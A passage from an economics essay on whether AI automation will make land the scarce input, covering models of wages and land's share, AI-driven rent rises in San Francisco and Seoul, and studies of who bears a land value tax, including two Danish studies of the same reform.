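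The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the set of human tasks can shrink. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of projects that still needed a person fell from 97.5% to 58.7%, a 40% drop in about a year, compared with the historical rate of 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti use.

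The index measures what AI can do in tests of computer-based work, while the historical rate measures what firms actually use. Adoption could lag behind test results by many years. But even after a large discount for that lag, computer-based work seems to be automating faster than the historical rate. There is no comparable evidence for nursing or wiring, and the programming study suggests that the tasks AI has not yet mastered still limit output.

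### When computers can do every necessary job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks instead what happens once the bottlenecks are gone. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can do any kind of work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that compute grows without bound.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more and more of as it grows, from supplementary work, which it could keep growing without. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, and the arts and hospitality probably are not. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, its price would rise without limit as everything else expanded, until it was worth using the compute to automate it. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. Some supplementary work may remain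 purely human because people do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the end is

output = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all workers, and A is what a unit of compute produces. People and computers used to multiply each other's output, and now they merely add to it. A worker earns what the replacement compute would cost. If replacing a nurse takes 100 units, each of which produces 50 cents' worth of output an hour, the nurse earns $50 an hour. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). With H at 100, the share falls from 50% to 10% to 1% as Q grows from 100 to 900 to 9,900, although the nurse's wage stays the same.

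Human work could stay scarce for some time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of the brains in about 16 to 23 years. The comparison is crude, since replacing a worker may take far more or far less computing than a brain does, and the figure for computers comes from a 2023 source.

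In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so output grows as fast as compute, or at some multiple of that rate if AI also does the science. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy builds machines out of its own output, so more output means more machines.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers must pay them at least that much. But this holds only if workers already have everything they need to produce, including land. Otherwise, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this in a footnote, where he claims only that the combined income from work, land and other scarce inputs rises, so a worker who owns no land could still end up worse off.

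Individual workers have no guarantee in either case. If a shortage of compute delays automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and the delay comes from working out how to automate a task, the pay for a skill drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that requires it.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that the result about wages applies to the present. Restrepo compares an economy without computers to one with full automation, and workers might well gain from that whole change but lose in the move from today's partial automation to full automation. The three also worry that the owners of AI could acquire enough political power to stop workers from being paid what they add to output.

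Their strongest objection concerns unlimited compute. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. Specialised AI chips kept improving quickly for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms helped more, and between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Algorithmic improvements will also reach limits, after which each further increase in compute will cost proportionally more. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people for visual tasks that computers can already do will remain worthwhile for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year. If compute stops growing while replacing people is still expensive, labour's share need not fall to zero.

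### Work that people want from a person

Restrepo's ceiling on wages would not apply to work that no amount of compute can replace. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as an example, because people watch sport to see human beings struggle and win. The economist Alex Imas expects a great deal of such work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls it the relational sector and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans.

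People change what they buy as they get richer. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical shift of activity from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. If AI makes people richer, they may want more services performed by people, even if the price of those services doesn't rise.

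Imas adds that people want things partly because others cannot have them, a desire that is hard to satisfy permanently. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Art buyers have always cared who made the work, so we can infer little from this about what a patient would pay for a human nurse if a machine were better at the job. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch.

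Philip Trammell argues in a comment under the essay that we cannot predict future spending from what the rich buy today. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are hundreds of times richer now. Yet performers receive only a tiny share of total spending, presumably because inventors kept coming up with new things to buy. AI should speed up such invention. This objection is a serious problem for any forecast that labour will keep a large share of income. It is less serious for the claim that many people will still have jobs, and Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink.

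Workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a much larger economy. Suppose output is 100 today and workers receive two-thirds of it, or 67. If output rises tenfold and their share falls to 10%, they receive 100 and can buy about 50% more of whatever machines make. But if land took a steady 5% of all income, total rent would rise from 5 to 50, equal to half of workers' total earnings, up from 7.5% today.

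## Testing whether land becomes the scarce input

If land always took 5% of income, rents would grow as fast as the economy. Whether the share stays steady depends on how easily people can substitute other things for land. A firm that cannot afford a bigger site may build higher, and a household may accept a smaller garden and spend the money on something else. If such substitutions are easy, landowners have little power over a rich economy, but if they are hard, land could replace human labour as the input that limits everything else.

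### Ten times the machines on the same land

Suppose that machines, computers and robots do all the work and that factories can make more of them. Call their total quantity K, and let the quantity of land, N, be fixed. Output is

Y = (a·N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the earlier formula for tasks with land and machines in place of the tasks, so σ now measures how readily machines replace land. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = N^a·K^(1−a). Set N, K and Y to 1 at the start, and let a be 0.1, so that land earns 10% of income. If land earns what it adds to output, then

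total rent = a·Y^(1/σ)

The table shows what happens when the number of machines grows tenfold, and then a hundredfold.

| σ | Machines | Output | Total rent | Land's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×10 | ×5.3 | ×28 | 53% |
| 0.5 | ×100 | ×9.2 | ×84 | 92% |
| 1 | ×10 | ×7.9 | ×7.9 | 10% |
| 1 | ×100 | ×63 | ×63 | 10% |
| 2 | ×10 | ×8.7 | ×2.9 | 3.4% |
| 2 | ×100 | ×83 | ×9.1 | 1.1% |

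Land becomes more expensive in all three cases because more machines need the same sites, but its share of income approaches 100% only when σ is 0.5. In that case, output can never exceed ten times its starting level, however many machines people build. At σ = 2, a tenfold increase in machines almost triples landowners' income but raises machine owners' income more than ninefold.

Land's starting share of income matters less than σ. Even if land starts at 5% of income, Trammell and Patel's estimate for all natural resources, its share reaches 34% when σ is 0.5 and the number of machines grows tenfold.

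The tenfold increase in machines is an assumption, and it is hardest to justify at σ = 0.5, where landowners gain most. Each machine then earns 72% less than before the expansion, compared with 21% less at σ = 1 and 7% less at σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, investors would stop adding machines long before a tenfold increase unless machines also became 72% cheaper to make. If the cost of a machine only halves and investors want the same return as before, the number of machines grows about fivefold, rent grows 13-fold and land's share reaches 36%. A landowners' economy therefore needs both land that is hard to replace and machines that keep getting cheaper. Robots that build robots could keep lowering the cost of machines.

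### Workers competing with machines for land

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) makes the best-known argument that landowners would gain from automation. In its model, a machine can do exactly what a worker does, so employers care only about the total amount of human and machine labour. Production combines this labour with another input, which may be capital or land.

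Suppose 100 workers on a fixed amount of land produce 100 units, half of which goes to wages, and σ is 1. Adding one machine raises output by 0.50, which goes to the machine's owner. But the machine also adds to the supply of labour, so every worker's wage falls slightly. The 100 workers together lose 0.25, which goes to the landowners. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that when a small amount of machine labour is added, the workers' loss always equals the gain to whoever owns the other input.

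The outcome depends on whether people can make more of that input. If it is capital, the higher return attracts investment, the stock of capital catches up with the extra labour, and the wage can return to its old level. Workers' share of income still tends to zero, but in absolute terms they are no worse off. If the input is land, its supply cannot grow to match the extra labour, so real wages fall and landowners collect all the economic rent.

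This last claim concerns only economic rent, which is part of income. At σ = 1, the machines' owners still receive 90% of total income as a normal return on their investment. If σ is above 1, land need not limit growth. Korinek and Stiglitz show that land's share would rise if σ were below 1, but they do not estimate σ.

They also give a version of the argument in which production needs no land. Workers' pay might still buy as much of everything machines make, while people who live on rents and profits outbid them for homes near the city centre. The workers then move to the outskirts, spend more time commuting and end up worse off. In either version, the government could in principle tax the landowners and compensate the workers, so that everyone gained from the machines.

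As land takes more of the income, inventors also have more reason to save land, which could limit landowners' gains. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that if σ is below 1, all technical progress would in the long run go into getting more out of each site. Their conclusion comes from an older theory about labour-saving inventions and assumes that inventors can choose fairly freely which input to economise on. In the case with σ at 0.5 and ten times the machines, doubling the usefulness of every site raises output by 36%, but land's share drops from 53% to 36% and total rent falls by 8%.

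### How readily builders replace land

Nobody seems to have measured σ between land and everything else. The nearest evidence is from housing, where economists compare how builders behave on cheap and expensive land. Suppose land is a third of the cost of a house, and the price of land doubles while building costs stay the same. If σ is 1, builders put up twice as much building per square metre of land, and land remains a third of the cost. If σ is 0.5, they put up only 41% more, and land's share of the cost rises to about 41%.

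*Housing Productivity and the Social Cost of Land-Use Restrictions* (Albouy and Ehrlich, 2018) compares American metropolitan areas and finds that land is typically a third of the cost of housing and that σ is below 1. *The Production Function for Housing* (Combes, Duranton and Gobillon, 2021) studies newly built single-family houses in France and finds that land's share is about 35% and that σ is close to 1.

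Such studies capture only one way of using less land. People can also spend less of their income on housing and more on films, medicine or software, which take little land to produce, and this raises σ for the whole economy. Building rules lower it, because a builder who isn't allowed to add a storey cannot substitute other inputs for land. A σ as low as 0.5 for the whole economy over several decades would be surprising, but a value somewhat below 1 is quite possible and would be enough to make land's share rise slowly.

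### Land prices since 1870

Historical house prices provide a longer test, since machines and buildings have multiplied many times over while the land area of the rich countries has hardly changed. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger assembled house prices for 14 advanced economies in *No Price Like Home* (2017). Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly constant from the nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, then rose strongly. About 80% of the rise since the Second World War came from higher land prices rather than higher construction costs.

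The fixed-land model predicts the second half of this record but not the first. People in these countries became much richer between 1870 and 1950, yet they did not pay noticeably more for a home. Knoll and colleagues think transport explains the difference. Railways, steamships and later cars made an enormous amount of remote land usable, so the supply of useful land grew along with incomes. This expansion slowed after the war.

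Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015) looks at incomes instead of prices. Across large rich economies, capital's share of income after depreciation has risen since 1948, and all of the increase comes from housing. Outside housing, capital's share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. This suggests that property owners, rather than owners of machines, gained most from the post-war rise. But housing income includes returns on buildings as well as land. It also includes the rent that statisticians treat homeowners as paying themselves, so much of the gain went to ordinary households.

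Farmland is a major counterexample. According to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), Britain's farmland was worth about four years of national income in 1700, more than half of the country's wealth. Today it is worth a small fraction of one year's income. Its value fell relative to income even though σ between farmland and other inputs may have been low. Fertiliser, better seeds and imports from other continents multiplied the food that a given population could draw on, and people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. An economist in 1700 might well have predicted that farmers' landlords would eventually own everything, since food is essential and machinery can't replace it.

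A low σ speeds up such a fall. If σ is again 0.5 and the number of machines grows tenfold, but better methods make land 20 times as useful, land's share drops from 10% to about 5%, because land's usefulness has grown faster than the number of machines.

Farmland lost its importance because other land could do the same job, but city land has so far kept its importance. For a site in central London to lose it, some other place would have to offer the same neighbours. In *Landownership and the political economy of inequality* (Cheng, 2026), the journalist Mike Bird discusses why land remains central even in a digital economy and how its ownership entrenches inequality.

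### San Francisco and Seoul in the AI boom

Doucet reports that Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the American think tank EIG, argues that land will be one of the assets that gain value from AI. San Francisco and Seoul are the obvious places to check this, because people with new AI fortunes have been buying property there.

Rents in San Francisco had risen 26% to a record by late October 2026, according to La Vie Zine's *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights* (2026). Ludden (2026) reports in *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* that tenants have been bidding against each other and many residents fear they will have to leave. At the top of the market, a house listed at $6.5 million sold for more than $8 million, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'A million dollars over asking'* (2026).

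The increase in rents matters more for the argument than the mansion's price, because a house price also reflects what buyers expect to happen in the future. The part of the rent that pays for the site has probably risen by more than 26%. If half of a flat's rent originally paid for the building and that amount has not changed, the part that pays for the site has risen by 52%.

Home prices in San Francisco were also rising at their fastest rate in ten years last August, while those in Oakland, across the bay, stagnated. A typical one-bedroom flat rented for about $4,000 a month in San Francisco and $2,000 in Oakland, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates* (2026). Buyers in both cities face the same mortgage market, so interest rates cannot explain the difference. The comparison also shows that the scarcity is local. Oakland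 has not been a close enough substitute to share in the boom, so an estimate of AI's effect on land based on San Francisco alone would be far too high.

South Korea's boom comes from memory chips for AI. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix pay part of their profits to staff. *Gov't wary of chip boom liquidity spilling into housing market* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates that bonuses and cheap housing loans at the two companies could release up to 53 trillion won ($34.6 billion) by next year. In Dongtan, a new town south of Seoul near their factories, prices of flats rose 2.22% in one week in June. An 84-square-metre flat sold for 2.225 billion won, compared with 1.5 billion before September 2025, according to the Chinese report *首尔公寓连续72周上涨* (财联社, 2026).

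Much of this happened before anyone had been paid. After Samsung agreed its bonuses on 27 May, some sellers in Dongtan cancelled contracts and paid the buyers double compensation in order to sell for more. 凤凰网's *84平公寓售价超1000万！韩国房价暴涨* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, also describes asking prices near Dongtan station jumping by hundreds of millions of won before the bonuses were paid. Prices that rise because people expect money can fall again if they don't receive it.

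Seoul as a whole is a weaker example than Dongtan. By mid-June its flat prices had risen for 72 straight weeks, so the rise began in early 2025, more than a year before the Samsung agreement. The chip boom may have prolonged the rise, but it is unlikely to have started it. Price growth slowed from mid-October 2026, and in the last week of November prices fell 0.01%, according to Korea Real Estate Board figures in La Vie Zine's *Korea's land minister prioritizes housing construction as Seoul prices fall* (2026). Prices fell 0.35% in wealthy Gangnam and 0.57% in neighbouring Songpa, but still rose north of the river.

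In the same week, the cost of a jeonse lease in Seoul rose by 0.09%. A jeonse tenant hands over a large deposit instead of paying monthly rent, and the landlord keeps whatever the deposit earns. The increase suggests that rents kept rising while prices fell, though jeonse is an imperfect measure of rent because the size of the deposit also depends on interest rates. If rates are 4%, a deposit of 500 million won earns the landlord 20 million won a year. At 3%, the landlord needs 667 million to earn the same amount, so jeonse deposits can rise by a third without any change in the underlying rent.

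Ozimek's claim is convincing for land near the AI industry, but it is much less clear that landowners as a group are gaining. When engineers move to San Francisco, they stop bidding for homes elsewhere, so some of the city's extra rent is rent that other cities lose. Outside greater Seoul, Korean flat prices fell by 0.01% in that last week of November. Advisor Perspectives (2023) predicted such a split, with land near AI centres becoming much more valuable and offices elsewhere losing value because companies would need fewer staff. To test whether land's share of income is rising, one would have to compare a whole country's total land rents with its income.

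One can't infer σ from the San Francisco figures either. If local incomes had grown by 10%, for example, a 26% rise in rents would correspond to a σ of about 0.4. But developers can't plan and finish many blocks of flats within a year, so land always looks hard to replace at the start of a boom. The long-run σ, which determines who ends up with the income, should be higher.

### What AI does to interest rates

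The AI boom also affects interest rates, which further complicates the test. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with home buyers for the same savings. Sen (2026), in *The Midterms Made Room for Housing in the AI Economy*, describes how shares linked to the AI buildout fell significantly after the American midterm elections in November 2026, while long-term interest rates fell modestly and housing shares surged. Mohtashami (2026), in *The Economic Battle for 2027*, attributes part of a fall in the yield on ten-year government bonds to fears that the boom was slowing.

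If they are right, AI is raising home prices in San Francisco through higher incomes and holding prices down elsewhere in the country through higher interest rates. This would be a small version of the effect that Trammell and Patel's forecast implies, with downward pressure on land prices even where rents are rising. But the evidence is thin, because it covers only a few weeks of market movements, and housing companies' share prices reflect the expected profits of builders and lenders as well as the value of land.

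Cheap credit can also raise prices in a single area. Samsung offers its staff housing loans of up to 500 million won at 1.5% interest. A full loan costs 7.5 million won a year in interest, compared with 20 million at 4%. Some of the price rise in Dongtan therefore probably reflects how much chip workers can borrow, rather than how much they value living there.

### Scarcity made by building rules

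San Francisco had a housing shortage before the AI boom, and earlier technology booms had already driven out many residents. When a city allows few new homes, higher incomes raise rents, whatever the source of those incomes. The question is how much of a site's price reflects a shortage of land rather than limits on building.

In *The Impact of Building Restrictions on Housing Affordability* (2003), Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko proposed a way to separate the value of land from the value of permission to build on it. For example, a house might sell for $900,000, cost $400,000 to build, and stand on 5,000 square feet of land. The remaining $500,000 comes to $100 a square foot. But if similar houses with larger gardens sell for only $20 more per extra square foot, the land is worth $100,000, and the other $400,000 is the price of permission to have a house there. Glaeser and Gyourko found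 large gaps between these two measures in several expensive American cities. A land tax would also fall on that $400,000, but looser building rules could eliminate much of it.

Austin, Texas, is the usual example of new building lowering rents. The city added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, and rents fell 16–22% from their 2022 peak. *To Solve Affordability We Must End Scarcity*, from America's Undoing, objects that Austin could spread onto ranch land at $5,000 an acre, whereas an acre in the core of San Francisco costs $20–40 million. The objection is fair for low houses. At $30 million an acre, each home needs $1.5 million worth of land if 20 houses share the acre, but only $150,000 worth if 200 flats do. Owners would ask more for an acre that could hold 200 flats, but if the whole city allowed that density, they would also have to compete with every other landowner there.

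*Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, by Wieland, Louie and Mondragon, finds that in American cities between 2000 and 2020, faster income growth went with the same additional growth in prices, housing and population however tight a city's constraints on housing supply were. On the standard view, rising incomes should lead to higher prices in cities that restrict building and more homes in permissive ones. The finding challenges the idea that building restrictions explain why housing is so much more expensive in some cities than in others. If this holds for the AI boom, prices will rise even in permissive cities as their residents get richer.

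The result depends on how well researchers measure constraints. A common method draws a circle around each city and counts how much of the land inside is water or steep hillside. Around Los Angeles, this misses much of the growth in outlying places such as Lancaster and Palmdale. Poor measures could hide a real difference between cities. Comparisons between cities also cannot show what would happen if nearly all of them loosened their rules together, which may be a realistic possibility. A third of American states passed major housing reforms in 2026, according to a post by Robert Puentes on the Lincoln Institute's *Uso de suelo y zonificación*. Typical reforms allow small second homes on existing plots, drop parking requirements and permit more housing near public transport.

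### Cheaper building, longer journeys and fewer commutes

Critics of the land argument have a good case that AI could also make land less scarce. The farmland example shows that a fixed input can lose importance even while demand for what it produces keeps growing.

Robots might make construction much cheaper, especially for tall buildings, whose cost per flat rises with height. This could enrich landowners at first. In the earlier example, a plot's flats bring in $50,000 a year, of which $40,000 covers the building. If the cost of building halves and the flats still let for the same amount, the site earns $30,000 instead of $10,000. That gives every other owner a reason to build as well, and the new flats bring rents down. If the same block eventually lets for $28,000, the site earns only $8,000, less than the original $10,000. Cheaper construction therefore makes building rules matter more,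 because if they prevent new building, rents stay up and the owner keeps the $30,000.

Self-driving vehicles could repeat what the railways did. The area that commuters can reach grows with the square of the distance they will travel. If people who can sleep or work on the way accept a journey of an hour instead of 45 minutes, at the same speed, the area within reach grows by 78%. The advantage of a central plot shrinks too. Someone who lives 40 minutes further out and commutes on 220 days a year spends an extra 293 hours travelling. If that person would pay $30 to avoid an hour of driving, a central home is worth about $8,800 a year more to them. If they would pay only $10 to avoid an hour in a self-driving car, it is worth about $2,900 a year more.

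If incomes triple, however, people may value their time three times as highly, which would bring the central plot's advantage back to $8,800. Cheap, comfortable travel would also put more vehicles on the road, and congestion could cancel part of the gain. Some of the rent that central landowners lost would go to owners further out, so total rent would fall by less than rent in the centre.

If machines did most of the work, people would not need to live near a job. This is potentially the most serious threat to the value of city land. So far, however, the AI industry's staff are paying record rents in San Francisco, even though they could do much of their work from anywhere. According to Advisor Perspectives, companies choose to be near AI centres so that they can hire researchers and learn from the leading firms. Both reasons would weaken if AI did the research.

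People who no longer commute would still care where they live. They might want to be near family, a good beach or an old city centre, and some would pay simply to have an address that others cannot get. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, rentiers who have no jobs outbid workers for the best locations. Demand for scarce places could therefore survive the end of commuting, but rents beside office districts would fall relative to rents beside parks and coasts.

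## Working out who pays a land tax and what it does to rents

Owners of the best sites will collect rent in the future, whether those sites are near offices or beaches. A land value tax moves that income to the government only if owners cannot pass the tax on to their tenants. Economists call this a question of incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who sends in the payment.

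### Why the owner cannot add the tax to the rent

Suppose a city charges landlords $1,000 a year for every flat. Some planned flats are no longer profitable, so builders put up fewer, and rents rise until building is profitable again. Tenants therefore bear much of the tax, although landlords send in the money.

A tax on the site has no such effect, because the supply of sites stays the same. The owner of the plot near the city centre already charges $10,000 a year for its location, which is the most people will pay. If the owner now owes $6,000 in tax and asks for $16,000, the tenant can move to a similar plot. The owner of that plot owes the tax too, but would rather let it for $10,000 than leave it empty and still owe $6,000. The economist Edwin Seligman argued, in a passage reprinted in *The ABC of taxation*, that the landlord would go on charging the same rent if the government abolished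 the tax, because only the demand of occupiers determines the rent.

This assumes that the owner was already charging what the site is worth. A landlord who had been charging a long-standing tenant $8,000 might use the tax as a reason to ask for $10,000, and rent control can hold a rent below the site's value for decades. The form of the lease also matters. In *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation*, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied 5,200 changes in German municipal property taxes and found that landlords passed higher taxes on to renters in full. The tax fell on buildings as well as land, so tenants should have borne only part of it. One likely reason they bore all of it is that German landlords can bill tenants for the tax separately from the rent.

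### What a buyer pays for taxed land

If the government charges a yearly tax at a rate t on the price of the land, a buyer receives R − tP in the first year instead of R. Putting this into the price formula gives P = (R − tP)/(r − g), and therefore

P = R/(r − g + t)

The tax lowers the price of land in the same way as a higher interest rate. Today's price falls by the present value of all the tax that buyers expect to pay later, which economists call capitalisation. For the plot with $10,000 of rent, 5% interest and 2% growth, a 5% tax cuts the price from about $333,000 to $125,000 and raises $6,250 a year. The owner keeps $3,750 of the rent, and dividing that by 0.03, the interest rate minus the growth rate, gives the same price of $125,000.

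| Yearly tax on the land price | Price of the plot | Tax | Left for the owner | Rent the tenant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $333,333 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $250,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $125,000 | $6,250 | $3,750 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $76,923 | $7,692 | $2,308 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $43,478 | $8,696 | $1,304 | $10,000 |

A 5% tax on the price of land takes 62.5% of the rent. Doubling the rate to 10% raises only $1,442 more, because the higher rate lowers the price further. The share of the rent that the government receives, t/(r − g + t), also depends on the interest rate. If AI pushed interest rates up to 20%, a 5% tax would take only 22% of the rent, or about $2,200. A government that wanted a steady share would have to tax the rent itself or keep adjusting the rate.

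### Cheaper to buy, but not to use

The last column of the table is the same in every row because a land tax changes who receives the income from a scarce site but doesn't by itself make the site cheaper to use. Suppose an AI boom raises the plot's rent by 52%, the increase calculated above for sites in San Francisco. The tenant pays $5,200 more whether or not there is a tax. With a 5% tax already in place, $3,250 of that goes to the government and $1,950 to the owner. The tenant gains only if the government spends the money on something that benefits the tenant.

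People who buy a home to live in are in much the same position. The yearly cost of owning a plot is the interest on the money tied up in it, plus the tax, minus the rise in its price. Without the tax this comes to $16,667 − $6,667, or $10,000. With the tax it is $6,250 + $6,250 − $2,500, which is also $10,000. The lower price does help buyers who have a good income but little cash, since a 20% deposit on the plot drops from about $67,000 to $25,000.

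### The loss falls on whoever owns the land that day

Whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax loses about $208,000. Someone who buys it a year later pays $6,250 a year in tax but is no worse off, because the land was cheaper by about the amount the previous owner lost. Neidle (2026) calls this the "hot potato" problem in *What would a land value tax actually do?*. An owner who sold to an AI engineer the week before the announcement keeps the whole gain, and the engineer takes the loss. If the engineer borrowed 80% of the price, the debt now exceeds the value of the plot by about $142,000. A land tax therefore works well for taxing future increases in rent but poorly for taxing the people who profited from past ones.

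A land tax lowers prices more if the government fixes the revenue it wants than if it fixes the tax rate. Neidle takes a plot worth £10 million and a government that wants £128,000 a year from it, which is 1.28% of the price. At a discount rate of 3%, that annual bill has a present value of £4.27 million, so the price drops by 42.7% to £5.73 million. To keep collecting £128,000, the government has to raise the tax rate to 2.23%. If it leaves the rate at 1.28%, the formula gives a price fall of only 30%, and revenue is about £90,000.

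The calculation changes again when a land tax replaces taxes that buyers already deduct from their offers. Neidle models a land tax in England that would replace council tax, which households pay every year, and stamp duty, which buyers pay on a purchase. Because total tax stays the same, average prices would hardly move. But the average home in Kensington and Chelsea would lose about 27% of its value, while homes in Blackpool and Hartlepool would gain 40–70%. These are rough estimates, and a discount rate of 6% instead of 3% would about halve them. Tenants in Blackpool would not share in the gain, because the owner of a site benefits from a tax cut on it for the same reason that the owner bears a tax increase.

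Not all landowners are rich. In Denmark in 2001, the bottom 70% of people by income held a little over half the value of the land. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey (2022), in *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation*, find that a government interested only in efficiency should take all the land value, but that one which also cares about distribution may do better to take less, depending on which households hold the land. A government introducing the tax also has to decide whether to compensate the losers or phase it in so slowly that they hardly notice.

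### Two studies of the same Danish reform

Danish municipalities have taxed land since 1926, which makes Denmark a good place to check whether the tax lowers prices. In 2007 a reform cut the number of municipalities from 270 to 98, and merged municipalities that had set different rates had to adopt a single one. The rate rose in 139 areas, by an average of 0.34 percentage points, and fell in 105, by an average of 0.26.

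In *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (2017), Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou studied 211,209 sales of single-family houses in Denmark between 2001 and 2008. In 2003, average prices were almost identical in the areas where the tax would rise and those where it would fall. By 2007, houses in the areas where it rose sold for 78,000 kroner less, a gap of about 5%. After adjusting for other differences, they found that each extra 0.1% of a house's value in yearly land tax lowered its price by 4.3%. A buyer who expects to pay an extra krone every year will offer 1/r kroner less, where r is the discount rate, so the result implies a rate of 0.1 ÷ 4.3, or 2.3%. Danish households faced interest rates of about 2–3% after inflation, so the economists concluded that buyers had deducted the full cost of the tax from the price. They reached the same conclusion in the published version, *Land Tax Changes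 and Full Capitalisation* (2018).

The estimate is less precise than "full" implies, since its margin of error covers discount rates from about 1.5% to 5%. The effect also shrank to 2.5% in 2008, but Høj and colleagues put little weight on that year because the financial crisis had begun and new official valuations had just raised assessed land values by half on average.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no detectable effect on prices. They followed prices until 2019, using successive sales of the same homes, and compared each town with neighbours it had merged with. They predicted each town's tax change from its tax rate and population in 1995, so that recent local decisions would not distort the comparison. They also used the fact that a land tax matters more for a home whose value is mostly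 land. If buyers deducted the full cost of future tax from what they paid, a yearly tax of 1% of a home's value should cut its price by about 29% at the Danish rental yield of 3.4%. The study's estimate is a 3% rise, with a margin of error that excludes any fall greater than about 13%.

They attribute the earlier result to holiday homes. Towns where the tax fell had many more of them, and prices in those towns began to outpace prices elsewhere at about the time of the reform. They also find a large price effect, with an implied discount rate of 2.4%, when they include holiday homes without adjusting for them. The effect disappears when they exclude holiday homes and adjust for how common such homes were in each area.

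This finding of no effect on prices seriously weakens the case for full capitalisation in Denmark, but it isn't conclusive. When Nielsson and colleagues use only the differences between towns, they cannot rule out full capitalisation at a discount rate of 5%. They also have trouble explaining their result. Their main suggestion is rent control. About half of Danish households rent, nearly all private rents are controlled, and the main types of control let landlords add a tax increase to the rent. If a site is worth $10,000 a year but the controlled rent is $7,000, a landlord who owes $2,000 more in tax can charge $9,000, and the tenant will stay because the rent is still below $10,000. The owner's income after tax does not change, so the price doesn't change either. But Nielsson and colleagues have no data on rents, and they also find no effect on the prices of single-family houses, most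 of which are owner-occupied.

Buyers may give little thought to taxes many years ahead. If so, they overpay for land, and later owners share the burden of the tax with present ones. That doesn't shift the tax to tenants where landlords can already charge what the market will bear, because a landlord who paid too much for a plot can't get more rent for it than a neighbour who paid less. So, except under rent controls like Denmark's, the case that tenants escape the tax is stronger than the case that present owners bear all of it.

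### Savers who move from land into machines

Land prices could also fall by less than the formula predicts because of the way people save. In *The Surprising Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent*, Feldstein (1977) notes that people can save for retirement by owning either land or produced capital, such as machines. Suppose they want to hold $600 billion in total, split equally between the two. If a tax cuts the value of land to $200 billion, they need another $100 billion of machines to retire as planned. The extra machines make every site more productive and push down the return on savings. For our plot, the rent might rise to $10,500 and the interest rate fall to 4.5%. With the tax, the price would then be $10,500 ÷ 0.075, or $140,000, rather than $125,000. Feldstein shows that the price of land could even be higher than before the tax.

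In this model, capital owners bear part of the tax through lower returns, while workers gain from higher wages. Tenants pay $500 more for the plot because it has become more productive, not because the landlord has passed the tax on.

Feldstein warned that his conclusions would change if the government used the revenue to accumulate capital or support the elderly. Calvo, Kotlikoff and Rodriguez (1979), in *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent*, replied that the effect vanishes if people also save for their heirs. Such families adjust their bequests, so the tax does not lead them to own more machines, and landowners bear all of it. *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent in an Altruistic Overlapping Generations Economy* argues that this reply can fail. George Fane showed in 1984 that the old answer also holds without any concern for heirs if the government gives landowners bonds worth as much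 as they have lost. Savers then hold the bonds in place of the lost land value and have no need for more machines.

In most of these models, the results depend on how the government uses the revenue. Petrucci (2004), in *On the Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent with Infinite Horizons*, finds that landowners bear the whole tax if the government compensates consumers with lump-sum payments. Petrucci's *The Incidence of a Tax on Pure Rent in a Small Open Economy* finds that in a small country open to foreign investment, a land tax that funds such payments even reduces capital formation.

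Feldstein's conclusion that workers gain also depends on machines making them more productive. If a machine does exactly what a worker does, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model, more machines lower wages and raise rents. The shift in savings would then return to landowners part of what the tax took, at the workers' expense.

### Whether the tax gets more homes built

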